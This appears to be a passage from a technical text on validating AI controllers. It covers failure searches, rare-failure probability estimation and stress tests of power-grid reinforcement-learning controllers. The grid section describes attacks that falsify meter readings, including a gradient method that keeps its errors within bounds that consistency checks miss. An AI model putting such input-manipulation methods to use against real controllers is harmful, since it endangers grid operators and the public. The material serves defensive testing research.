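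Testers should choose the measure of difference as carefully as the failure criterion. For the grid controller, if the measure used all 59 line loadings, the search would count the same failure on a warm day and a cold day as two discoveries. It would be more useful to compare which line overloads first and which action came just before. The extra reward also means the search no longer looks only for the most likely failure, so testers should run it both with and without that reward.

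### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search exploits any weakness that leads to a failure, including mistakes in the simulator. If a simulator lets a generator change its output instantly, the search may find an overload that no real generator could cause. A more detailed simulator has fewer such mistakes but is often too slow for a long search.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first found a failure in a low-fidelity simulator and copied its disturbances into a high-fidelity one. There, the search started a few steps before the end of the copied run, where little was left to learn. Each time it found a failure, it started further back, until it could produce the whole failure from the beginning. It could depart from the copied disturbances to correct for small differences between the simulators.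 If it moved back five times in a row without finding a failure, it rejected the original failure as a product of the low-fidelity simulator.

The test was again a car approaching a pedestrian. In each case, the cheap simulator lacked something that the detailed one had:

| Shortcut in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Detailed steps after the transfer | Detailed steps in a direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
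| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded numbers | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of sensor errors | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No laser-based perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The transfer reduced the number of detailed steps in every case. In the first three, however, the simplified and detailed steps together outnumbered the steps in the direct search, so the method saves computation only if a simplified step takes much less of it than a detailed one. In the third case, a simplified step would have to take less than about a quarter of the computation of a detailed one.

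The difference in running time can be large. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer also moved a failure into DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from Nvidia. The move took 4,060 steps and ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 135,000 steps would take about two weeks. They did not run such a search in DriveSim, and the car still used the same simple driving program, so the result shows only that the method can work in an industrial simulator.

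The transfer can miss failures that have no close equivalent in the fast simulator. For example, a fast grid calculation that ignores voltage will never show a voltage collapse. Testers should keep part of their budget for direct searches in the detailed simulator. They should also treat a rejected failure as doubtful, not disproved, because the five-attempt rule only limits effort.

### From single failures to sets of failures

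An engineer who knows one failing sequence doesn't know how far the problem extends. The overload in the frozen-meter scenario might occur only if the meter freezes at 6.40 p.m., or it might occur if the meter freezes at any time in the evening. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues note in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) that falsification usually covers only a limited part of the possible failures. More recent methods try to describe the whole set of failures.

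Dietrich and colleagues map the starting conditions that lead to failure. In one of their tests, a car has to brake behind another without hitting it. They began with conditions that a simplified model classed as safe, assuming that the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared. They then simulated a car that could brake at only 3. A statistical model predicted which starting conditions would end in a collision, and the algorithm mostly chose its next run near the predicted boundary, where the predictions were least certain. It chose some runs at random to avoid missing a separate region of collisions.

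Finally, they drew a simple shape around all the predicted failures. For the grid controller, the result could be a region on a chart of demand against battery charge. If failures occur in two distant corners of the chart, a single shape would also include the safe area between them. Dietrich and colleagues suggest drawing a separate shape around each cluster.

Other methods describe sets of disturbance sequences. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) generates these sequences with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. The simulator ranks the sequences by safety margin, and the next version of the model trains on those with the smallest margins. After several rounds, the model generates sequences that cause many different failures.

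*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly shifts its random sampling towards the worst runs so far. On a measure of how well the samples matched the true failures, the diffusion model scored 0.89 and the older method 0.64. In one scenario, the older method missed two regions that contained many of the true failures. The comparison was possible because random trials had produced enough failures to show the true pattern, which they would not do for a system that fails very rarely.

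*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling to commercial driving software, which fails far less often than the simple programs in earlier studies. It then used principal component analysis, which reduces many examples to a few underlying patterns. These patterns caused collisions in the original scenarios and in similar ones when the researchers fed them back into the simulator. This is a step towards explaining failures, but the search can still settle on one type of failure or fit the training scenarios too closely. The paper lists both of these old problems as future work.

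### When a search finds nothing

The search by Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. They say they can't tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. The random trials in the same study would have suggested that all the encounters were safe. Random false readings were similarly misleading about the grid controller that Tjhay and colleagues tested.

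A search can also miss a failure because the testers left out the disturbance that causes it. The aircraft simulations had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed, so no amount of computing could have found a near-collision caused by a sensor error or by a pilot who ignored an instruction. Corso and colleagues write in their survey that confidence grows with the number of tests. That is reasonable only for the disturbances the search could choose, and a search that keeps returning to one region adds little confidence about the others.

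Testers can partly measure how often a search misses faults by planting known faults in a copy of the controller. Suppose they plant ten, such as a rule that ignores line D after sunset, and the search finds six within its normal budget. If the same search found no faults in the real controller, that would be weak evidence of safety, because it missed four of the planted ones. Planted faults tend to be simpler than real ones, so even finding all ten would not prove that the controller is safe. A report of an unsuccessful search should at least state the permitted disturbances, the number of simulated steps and the share of planted faults found.

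## Estimating how often the system will fail

When testers search for failures, they select disturbances for the harm they do, however rare they are, so a failure they find may happen every week or once in a thousand years. To estimate how often a system will fail, testers have to draw disturbances at the rates they expect in service, or correct for the difference in rates afterwards.

### When no run fails

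Suppose each simulated day has the same probability p of ending in a failure, independently of the other days. The probability that n days all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a grid controller passes all n days of a test, the 95% upper bound on its daily failure probability is the value above which a controller would pass all n days less than 5% of the time. After 300 days without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 100. Showing with 95% confidence that the controller fails on fewer than 1 day in 10,000 takes about 30,000 days without a failure, or about 47,000 days if the test allows one failure. Testers should fix the number of days in advance so that they can't keep testing until the bound happens to look good.

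The formula is valid only if the trials are independent. A simulated day contains 288 decisions, so 105 days contain more than 30,000, but these don't count as separate trials because one decision can affect later ones. For example, a controller that wrongly empties the battery at noon is still short of power at six. The whole day is the smallest unit that can reasonably count as one trial.

The trials must also represent the conditions the system will face in service. If 2% of real days have storms but none of the simulated days do, a controller could run for 30,000 simulated days without failing and still fail in every storm, or on one real day in 50.

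Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, and a fleet of that size would need only five months at the same pace. But a fleet that large is already carrying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock wanted the evidence before cars did so.

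### The cost of plain sampling

An upper bound shows only that the failure rate is below some value. To estimate the rate itself, testers need to observe failures. If the true failure rate p is small, an estimate from n independent runs has a relative standard error (the typical error as a share of the true rate) of about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 failures. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, that requires about 10 million runs, or more than three years of computing time at ten seconds per run.

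Kalra and Paddock reached similar numbers for road deaths. To measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, testers would have to record 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. If driverless cars really cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. A fleet of 3,000 cars would take 13 years to drive the first distance and 17 years to drive the second. If driverless cars cause only 5% fewer deaths, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles.

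### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let I(x) be 1 if disturbance x causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the probability density of x in service. The tester chooses another density, q(x), that produces more failures. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P_fail = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

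The right-hand side is the average of I(x) × p(x)/q(x) over samples from q. The tester therefore draws disturbances from q, gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), and divides the sum of the weights by the number of runs. If a disturbance is a thousand times more likely under q than under p, a failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a meter error follows a standard normal distribution and causes an overload whenever it exceeds 4.265, so the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000. If the tester samples from a normal distribution centred on 4.265 instead of zero, half of the runs fail. The weight of a failure is e^(a²/2 − ax), where a = 4.265 and x is the meter error. An error of 4.265 has a weight of 0.00011, and an error of 5, which is much rarer in service, has a weight of 0.000005.

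The number of runs needed depends on how much the weighted results vary. The average of their squares is e^(a²) times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2a, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Subtracting the true probability squared, which is 10⁻¹⁰, leaves a variance of 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.8 times the squared probability. A relative standard error of 10% takes 4.8/0.1², or about 500 runs, instead of 10 million.

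A poor choice of q can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose errors below −4.265 also cause an overload, so the true probability is 2 in 100,000. Samples centred on 4.265 will practically never fall that low. The tester will report 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% and have no sign that the estimate leaves out half of the failures.

One precaution is to draw a share α of the samples from the targeted distribution and the rest from the original one. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so one unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate. However, a few hundred samples from the original distribution are still unlikely to hit a second region as rare as this one.

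The zero-failure formula doesn't apply to weighted runs, because each result is no longer simply 0 or 1. Dietrich and colleagues derived an upper bound that does apply:

mean + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted results, N the number of runs, W the largest possible weight and β the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The test used a simulated four-rotor drone that had to stay within a height range. With a million runs, the new bound was 0.0138 and an ordinary bound from plain sampling was 0.0143, while 100 million plain runs put the true rate at about 0.0137. The improvement was small. Because the failure rate was above 1%, the test provides little evidence about how the bound performs when failures are rare.

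### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires some idea of where the failures are. Multilevel splitting approaches them in stages, using the safety margin. For the grid controller, it could work like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 random days and find the margin that separates the worst 100 from the rest, say 0.40. The probability of a margin below 0.40 is about 0.1.
2. Copy those 100 days until there are 1,000 again, and make small random changes to the disturbances in each copy. Accept a change only if the margin stays below 0.40, and accept changes towards unlikely disturbances less often, so that the days still follow the disturbance model.
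3. Find the margin that separates the worst 100 of the new days, say 0.25. About a tenth of the days below 0.40 are also below 0.25.
4. Repeat until the dividing margin reaches zero, and multiply the fractions.

If it takes five fractions of 0.1 to reach zero, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With ten changes to each copy, the procedure takes about 41,000 runs. At best, if the changes make the copies independent, its relative standard error is about 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision.

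The copies usually somewhat resemble their originals, though, so if none of the first 100 days involves a storm that cuts two lines, the later stages may never reach one. Splitting also works badly when a system goes from a comfortable margin to failure in one step, because it relies on margins that shrink before a failure.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, found a case where splitting did worse than plain sampling. They used a standard exercise in which a simulated car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Other researchers had proved that a neural-network controller would succeed from any position in a given range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed about 1.6 times in 100,000. The failures lay in a thin, irregular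 region that splitting explored poorly. With the same number of simulations, splitting had a mean squared relative error of 0.54, compared with 0.24 for plain sampling. Both errors are rough estimates from only ten repeats.

### Neural bridge sampling

Neural bridge sampling, the method that Sinha and colleagues proposed, replaces the hard cut-offs of splitting with gradual ones. Every failing run has a weight of 1, and a run with a positive margin m has a weight of e^(−βm). At the start β is zero, so all runs count equally. As β rises, runs far from failure count for less and less. Each stage then works as follows:

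1. The algorithm raises β until the average weight has fallen by a chosen factor, and redraws the runs in proportion to their new weights.
2. It moves each run to a nearby set of disturbances. The moves follow the gradient, which shows how the margin changes with each disturbance, but they also take account of how likely the disturbances are.
3. It estimates how much total probability remains compared with the previous stage. To do so, it compares both stages with a "bridge" distribution halfway between them, because two distributions that barely overlap give a very noisy comparison.
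4. A neural network learns to stretch and bend the runs of each stage into a standard normal shape. This makes neighbouring stages overlap more and reduces the noise further.

The final estimate is the product of the ratios from all stages and the share of runs that fail in the last one.

Sinha and colleagues used the method to compare two neural-network controllers in a car-racing game with randomly generated tracks. The controllers had average scores of 903 and 899, with standard deviations of nearly 50, so they would look equal on an ordinary benchmark. But the first failed badly, scoring 150 or less, on about 2.5 tracks in 100,000, more than twice the second's rate of about 0.95.

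These reference rates come from 2 million plain runs. Neural bridge sampling used at most 100,000 simulations per estimate, and its typical relative errors were about 48% and 35%, compared with about 100% for plain sampling. This is a large improvement, but a single estimate with a 48% error would not reliably distinguish the two controllers. The method also needs gradients, which aren't available from the game, so the researchers had to calculate them from a statistical model fitted to earlier runs.

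### Bayesian safety validation

Some tests return only pass or fail, with no margin to follow. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, designed a method for this case. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at every untested input and also how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, the algorithm chooses three new inputs:

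- one where the model is most uncertain, to look for failures in unexplored areas
- one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing, where the predicted chance of failure is near 50%
- one from inside the predicted failure region, drawn according to how likely it is in service

The first two choices favour likely inputs early on and spread out later. The algorithm runs the real system on all three inputs, refits the model and starts the next round. At the end, it lays a fine grid over all inputs, adds up the service probability of the points where the model predicts failure, and divides by the total service probability of all the grid points. This step needs no further runs of the system.

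Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that locates the runway for an aircraft landing itself. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 failed, whereas plain sampling would have produced only about six failures. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs.

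Nobody knows the network's true failure probability, so we can't tell from that experiment whether 0.0058 is right. Support for the estimate comes from three artificial problems with known answers, on which 999 runs gave estimates within 1% of the truth. All of these tests had only two inputs. At 500 points per input, two inputs require 250,000 points and five require more than 30 trillion, so larger problems need another way to add up the probabilities. For the grid controller, testers would first have to reduce a day of disturbances to a few numbers, such as when an outage starts and how long it lasts.

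### Failures that a finished search may have missed

When a search uses up its budget without finding a failure, testers want to know how likely it is that one remains. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues, 2023) presents a search algorithm that estimates this probability, bounds it and identifies the regions where undiscovered failures may lie. Testers can keep adding runs until the probability is low enough for them. The paper demonstrates the algorithm on mathematical test functions and a model of an F-16 fighter aircraft.

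A statistical model of the safety margin can also estimate the chance of failure on untested inputs. If it predicts a margin of 0.10 for one such input, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance of a negative margin there is about 2%. Where tests are sparse, the standard deviation is larger and so is the chance of a hidden failure.

This probability differs from the failure rate in service. A search may leave a 1% chance that a failure exists somewhere, but that failure, if it exists, could occur every winter evening. Pedrielli and colleagues leave systems with random behaviour to future work, so their method does not yet cover most language-model agents.

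Both Part-X and Bayesian safety validation estimate results for untested inputs from nearby tested ones, which is risky for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a small change in a program's input can change its output abruptly, so engineers can't assume that behaviour varies smoothly between tests. A controller with a faulty rule that applies only when the battery charge is exactly zero may pass tests at 1% and 2%, and neither result would reveal the fault.

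### Why a precise estimate can be wrong

Standard errors and confidence bounds cover only sampling error, not mistakes in the disturbance model, and the probability of a rare failure is very sensitive to those mistakes. In the meter example, if the standard deviation of the error is really 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of an error above 4.265 is about 5.3 in 100,000, more than five times the estimate. Moss and colleagues warn that their result likewise depends on the assumed distributions of approach angle and distance.

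Correlated trials cause a similar problem. Suppose testers create 30,000 simulated days by making 1,000 copies of each of 30 recorded days and adding random meter errors to each copy. If the weather and demand on the recorded day determine whether the controller fails, the testers have tried only 30 cases. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5%, not 0.01%.

Any change to the software creates another problem, because the old runs tested a different system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault could be. Testers need another long period without failures before they can be confident in the repair. This may be practical in simulation, where rerunning 30,000 days at ten seconds each takes three and a half days, but evidence from months of real operation is much harder to replace. Testers also can't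 simply reuse an importance-sampling distribution from the old version, because it targets the old failures and may miss new ones.

Repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054, less than four times as long after nearly 12 times as much testing. Testing tends to expose the frequent faults first, leaving rare ones that are hard to find. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

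### Evidence for very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly concerned with requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again, and after 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident of only about 53 more. To have a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, the system would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

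Engineers always know something about a system before they test it, such as how the developers worked, how similar systems performed and what analysts have proved about the design. Littlewood and Strigini include this knowledge in the formula as a prior belief, but they show that most of the confidence then has to come from that belief. In one version, prior evidence counts as b extra hours of running without failure. For a 50% chance of a million more hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test, b has to be 999,000, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the evidence.

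A developer's track record does not justify a belief that strong. If a method has produced n systems and all were sufficiently reliable, an observer who began with no opinion should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be too. After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one in 12 chance of falling short, even if it is similar to the earlier ones.

With conservative Bayesian methods, an assessor makes one limited statement instead of specifying a full prior distribution, and the calculation assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the grid controller fails on no more than 1 day in 100,000, and the requirement is 1 in 10,000. Under the least favourable distribution, the controller has a 90% chance of failing on exactly 1 day in 100,000 and a 10% chance of failing just more often than the requirement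 allows. About 8,300 days without a failure then raise the confidence that it meets the requirement to 95%. If the assessor starts only 50% sure, about 33,000 such days are needed. The method protects against an over-optimistic distribution, but the assessor still needs evidence for the initial 90%.

Another approach is to demand less of any single component. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants need separate safeguards as well. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If two such safeguards fail independently, they fail together less than once in a million demands, which would take 3 million trials to show directly.

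Two safeguards seldom fail independently, however, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose each fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but all the failures fall within the hardest 1% of demands, where each fails a tenth of the time. Both then fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found the same pattern in programs written by separate teams. Using several programs improved reliability, but much less than independence would imply.

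Bev Littlewood and John Rushby later proposed an upper bound on the failure probability of systems that pair a complex component with one simple enough that it may contain no faults. The bound is the complex component's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the simple one has any fault. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, any engineer can do this calculation. If the grid controller fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that its guard has a fault, the bound is 1 in 100,000. But the guard must also receive correct information. In the frozen-meter scenario, it calculated correctly but still let the dangerous command through.

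Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts had shifted to the test software and the rule for deciding whether a run failed. They argued that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and is not fixed at 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, as their earlier paper was commonly read to say. They therefore recommended that engineers design systems that are easier to test and state how confident they are in each claim.

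## Stress tests of power-grid controllers

Under the N-1 principle, grid operators already plan for the loss of any single line, transformer or other major component.

Suppose a city imports power over three identical lines that can each carry 100 megawatts (MW). At 240 MW, each line carries 80 MW, which is within its limit. But if one line goes out, the other two have to carry 120 MW each. They overheat and disconnect, and the city loses its supply. To meet N-1, operators have to limit the import to 200 MW, although the three lines could carry 300 MW. In a real grid, power doesn't divide evenly between lines, so operators have to calculate the effect of each outage separately.

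### What an AI controller adds

An N-1 check covers broken equipment, but an AI controller can also endanger a grid in which all the equipment works.

The controller may act on a false measurement. Suppose the city imports 180 MW, which is within the limit, and a false reading leads the controller to disconnect a healthy line. The other two carry 90 MW each, so nobody notices a problem. But the controller has used up the reserve operators were keeping for a real outage, so if a second line fails, the last one has to carry all 180 MW.

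A controller may also rely on a wrong forecast. Some controllers simulate the next five minutes to decide whether to act, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai note in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the forecast puts the busiest line at 0.93 of its capacity and the true figure is 1.02, a controller that acts only above 0.95 will do nothing.

Even with accurate data, the controller may choose a bad action. A substation that joins seven elements on two busbars (the metal bars that connect them) has 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, or 64 if mirror images count as one. Marchesini and colleagues exclude nine, which leaves 55. Their 36-substation grid has 59 lines but 66,978 possible switching actions, so checking every action takes much more work than checking every line outage.

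### False readings on a 14-bus grid

The study by Tjhay and colleagues, at the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, focused on falsified measurements. They tested a ready-made controller, trained by reinforcement learning, on a standard grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The controller ran for 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days, while one of three programs falsified its readings.

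The random program imitated faulty meters and lost data. At each step it had a fixed chance, set between 20% and 100%, of starting a new false reading. One in five false readings was zero, and the rest were the true value multiplied by a random factor. Each false reading lasted about six steps, so at the highest setting about six readings were false at any moment.

The gradient program imitated an attacker who makes small changes to all the readings at every step. It first estimated how much each reading affects the score L that the controller gives its preferred action:

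g_i ≈ [L(s + 0.01e_i) − L(s − 0.01e_i)] / 0.02

Here, s is the full set of readings, and e_i changes only reading i. The program then repeatedly moved every reading slightly in the direction that lowered the score, keeping each one within 10% of its true value. Earlier researchers had reported that the grid's own consistency checks miss errors of up to that size. A 10% error can hide an overload from a controller that acts when loading exceeds 0.95, because a true loading of 1.04 can appear as 0.94. The attack needs the controller's scores as well as its actions, so an outsider would probably need a copy of the controller.

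At each step, the learned program could leave the readings unchanged, replace up to three of them with zero or a very large number, or shift readings by up to 10% to push the controller towards a particular action. The program learned to estimate how much long-term damage each option would do.

Performance below is relative to the same controller without interference:

| Program | Total reward and survival time | Reward per action | Changed actions per 1,000 steps |
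|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance per step | Above 90% | Much lower | 6.1 |
| Random, 80% chance per step | Above 90% | Much lower | 26.6 |
| Gradient | Above 90% | Above 120% | 1.7 |
| Learned | Below 30% | Below 30% | 53.4 |

At the 80% setting, the random program changed about eight actions a day and the grid still survived more than 90% as long. The learned program changed about 15 a day. Changing about twice as many actions can hardly explain such a large difference in survival, so which actions changed and when must have mattered.

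The comparison between the two attacks is unfair, however, because the learned program could set readings to zero or to huge values, while the gradient program had to stay within 10%. The results therefore can't separate the effect of good timing from that of larger errors. A simple range check might catch many of the larger errors. Repeating the test with the learned program restricted to 10% would show how much of the damage a well-hidden attack can do.

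The high reward per action under the gradient program does not necessarily show that the controller withstood the attack, although Tjhay and colleagues interpret it that way. If total reward hardly changed, a ratio above 120% means that the controller acted at least a sixth less often. Acting less often reduces wear on the switches when the grid is quiet, but when the grid is stressed it could mean that the attack discouraged useful actions.

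### Measuring changed actions and recovery

Tjhay and colleagues also scored how similar each changed action was to the original, from 0 to 1, because a count of changed actions treats a slightly different switch setting the same as a completely different plan. Half of the score depends on whether the two actions affect the same substations. The other half depends on how many individual changes they share, with half credit for moving the same element to a different busbar. Suppose two actions each make four changes at the same substation. Two of the changes are identical, and a third moves the same element to a different busbar. The first half scores 1 and the second scores (2 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625, so the overall score is about 0.81.

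The average was 0.24 under the gradient program, 0.025 under the learned one and at most 0.005 under the random one. Random errors seldom changed how the controller rearranged a substation. They may mostly have led it to act when it would otherwise have done nothing, which would also explain the low reward per action.

The study measures recovery by comparing rewards with and without the disturbance. Degradation lasts from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and recovery lasts from there to the highest reward that follows. In one run with the gradient program, the reward fell for about 190 steps (16 hours) and then rose for about 110 steps (nine hours). Recovery may be incomplete, because the highest later reward may still be below normal.

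The recovery measures also conflict on how much harm the learned program did. The grid took longest to resemble its undisturbed state again under the learned program, averaging 1,057 steps, or nearly four days, compared with 452 under the gradient program and about 290–340 under the random one. Yet the learned program looks mild when judged by reward, with the fewest episodes of degradation per 1,000 steps and the shallowest average low point. A likely reason is that a blackout ends the run, so the worst outcomes leave no recovery to measure. Testers should report survival first and count a blackout as a failure to recover.

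Another measure, the area between the two reward curves, was 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78 as the random program's chance of interfering rose from 20% to 100%. More false readings shouldn't help the controller, so these swings are probably noise, and 35 episodes are too few for this measure.

Tjhay and colleagues also looked for readings that tended to be badly wrong when the controller changed its action. Under the gradient program, these included several line flows and the demand at substation 9. An operator could use this list to decide which meters to protect first. The list doesn't prove that any one reading caused the controller to change its action, because the program altered all the readings at once.

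A 14-bus model can't show whether a controller for a national grid would have the same weakness. A larger grid has more meters to check a false reading against, but also more that an attacker could falsify. The programs never disconnected a line, so the results don't cover a storm that cuts lines and corrupts data at the same time. Tjhay and colleagues also don't set the thresholds a controller would have to meet to pass, which they leave for future work with decision-makers.

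### What happens on larger grids

The results of Marchesini and colleagues suggest that a controller's success on a 14-bus grid does little to predict its success on larger grids. They trained standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on grids of three sizes and measured the share of a simulated month for which each controller kept the grid running. Among controllers that used switching actions, the best performers also followed simple rules borrowed from human operators, such as doing nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity.

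| Grid | Planned maintenance | Surprise line outages | Best survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | Yes | No | 99% |
| 36 substations | Yes | Yes | 29% |
| 118 substations | Yes | No | 19% |
| 118 substations, with batteries | Yes | Yes | 28% |

On the largest grid, survival was only 19% even without surprise outages, so the outages can't be the main reason for the drop. These controllers also had the easiest version of the task, with only 50 actions to choose from, picked because they tended to keep the grid running. But training stopped after 48 hours regardless of grid size, so longer training might narrow the gap. These results are for standard methods with a fixed amount of computing, and specialised controllers may do better.

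Marchesini and colleagues also trained one algorithm with a limit on overloads and a penalty that grew for as long as the controller exceeded it. On the 14-substation grid, the resulting controller did poorly at keeping the grid running, still exceeded the limit, and caused worse overloads than controllers trained without one. The researchers suspect that the extra constraint made the task too hard to learn. A controller trained with a safety limit therefore still needs to be tested to see whether it respects that limit.

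### When lines really go out

Van der Sar and colleagues tested controllers on a 14-bus grid while an opposing program disconnected lines. They compared a learned controller with one that does nothing and with a "greedy" one, which simulates every permitted action one step ahead and picks the best. The learned controller's results are averages over five training runs.

| Controller | Survival without attacks | Survival with attacks |
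|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 9.0% |
| Learned, trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Learned, trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% |

No controller completed a 28-day episode under attack. The greedy controller lasted about two and a half days and the learned controller a little over one day. Training with attacks improved performance under attack by one percentage point but reduced performance without attacks by 29 points.

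The attacks may have been too severe. Van der Sar and colleagues note that other researchers found the grid almost impossible to operate once certain lines were out, and they recommend repeating the experiments with a more balanced opponent. Some of these blackouts were probably unavoidable, but the greedy controller lasted almost twice as long against the same kind of opponent, so the learned controllers could have done better.

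The greedy method gets harder to use as the grid grows. It took about 0.37 seconds to check 133 actions, compared with 0.002 seconds for the learned controller to choose one. At that speed, checking the 66,978 actions of the 36-substation grid would take about three minutes of each five-minute step, and simulating each action would also take longer on a larger grid.

Performance in normal conditions was a poor guide to performance under attack. When van der Sar and colleagues limited the greedy controller to nine robust actions chosen by experts, its survival fell from 100% to 52% without attacks but rose from 9.0% to 9.9% under attack. An operator comparing the two versions only in ordinary simulations would have picked the one that did slightly worse under attack.

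Survival also depended heavily on a setting outside the neural network, the line load above which the controller could act. Without attacks, the same trained controllers survived 96% of the time when this threshold was 0.99 of a line's capacity. Survival fell to 87%, 67% and 19% at thresholds of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. At 0.80, the controllers did slightly worse than no controller. Needless switching can destabilise a healthy grid, so meter errors that overstate line loads could do harm just by making the controller act more often. Engineers should repeat the stress test whenever they change such a threshold, even if the neural network stays the same.

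These survival figures aren't comparable with those of Tjhay and colleagues, who divided by the undisturbed controller's survival time instead of the full episode length. The controllers and disturbances also differ, so even adjusted figures wouldn't show that lost lines are more dangerous than false readings. A useful next experiment would subject one controller to each disturbance separately and then to both together.

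### A shared test protocol

AI4REALNET, the European project that funded the INESC TEC study, is trying to make such tests comparable. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, covers the project's work up to September 2025. It describes a test protocol with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios across electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, so only some of them apply to power grids.

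The protocol includes programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, along with measures of recovery like those above. It also assesses operators' workload, their trust in the system and how usable they find it. These assessments could fill a gap in the simulator studies, which had no dispatcher.

CORDIS reports that the project's new controllers improved on earlier reinforcement-learning ones, but gives no scores on the 62 indicators. The choice of indicator can also change the result. In the INESC TEC study, the learned attack was the worst by one measure of recovery and among the mildest by another. With 62 indicators, almost any controller will do well on some, so operators should decide before a test which indicators a controller must pass and at what level.

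### Proving what a neural network will do

Formal verification can cover every possible disturbance within a stated range, whereas simulation tests only some of them. Tjhay and colleagues credit Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) with bringing such methods to neural networks for power-system security. The aim was to find where a network's answer changes and which small input changes make the answer wrong.

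An invented network with one unit shows the principle. It reads the loading x of a line and calculates

score = 20 × max(0, x − 0.90) − 1

The network discharges a battery if its score is above zero, which happens when the loading reading, x, is above 0.95. Suppose the true loading is 1.04 and the reading may be wrong by up to 5%. The lowest possible reading is then 0.988, which gives a score of 0.76. The score never falls as x rises, so this proves that the network will discharge the battery for all of the infinitely many readings in the range. If the error can reach 10%, the lowest reading is 0.936 and the score is −0.28, so the network would not discharge the battery and the check returns this reading as a counterexample.

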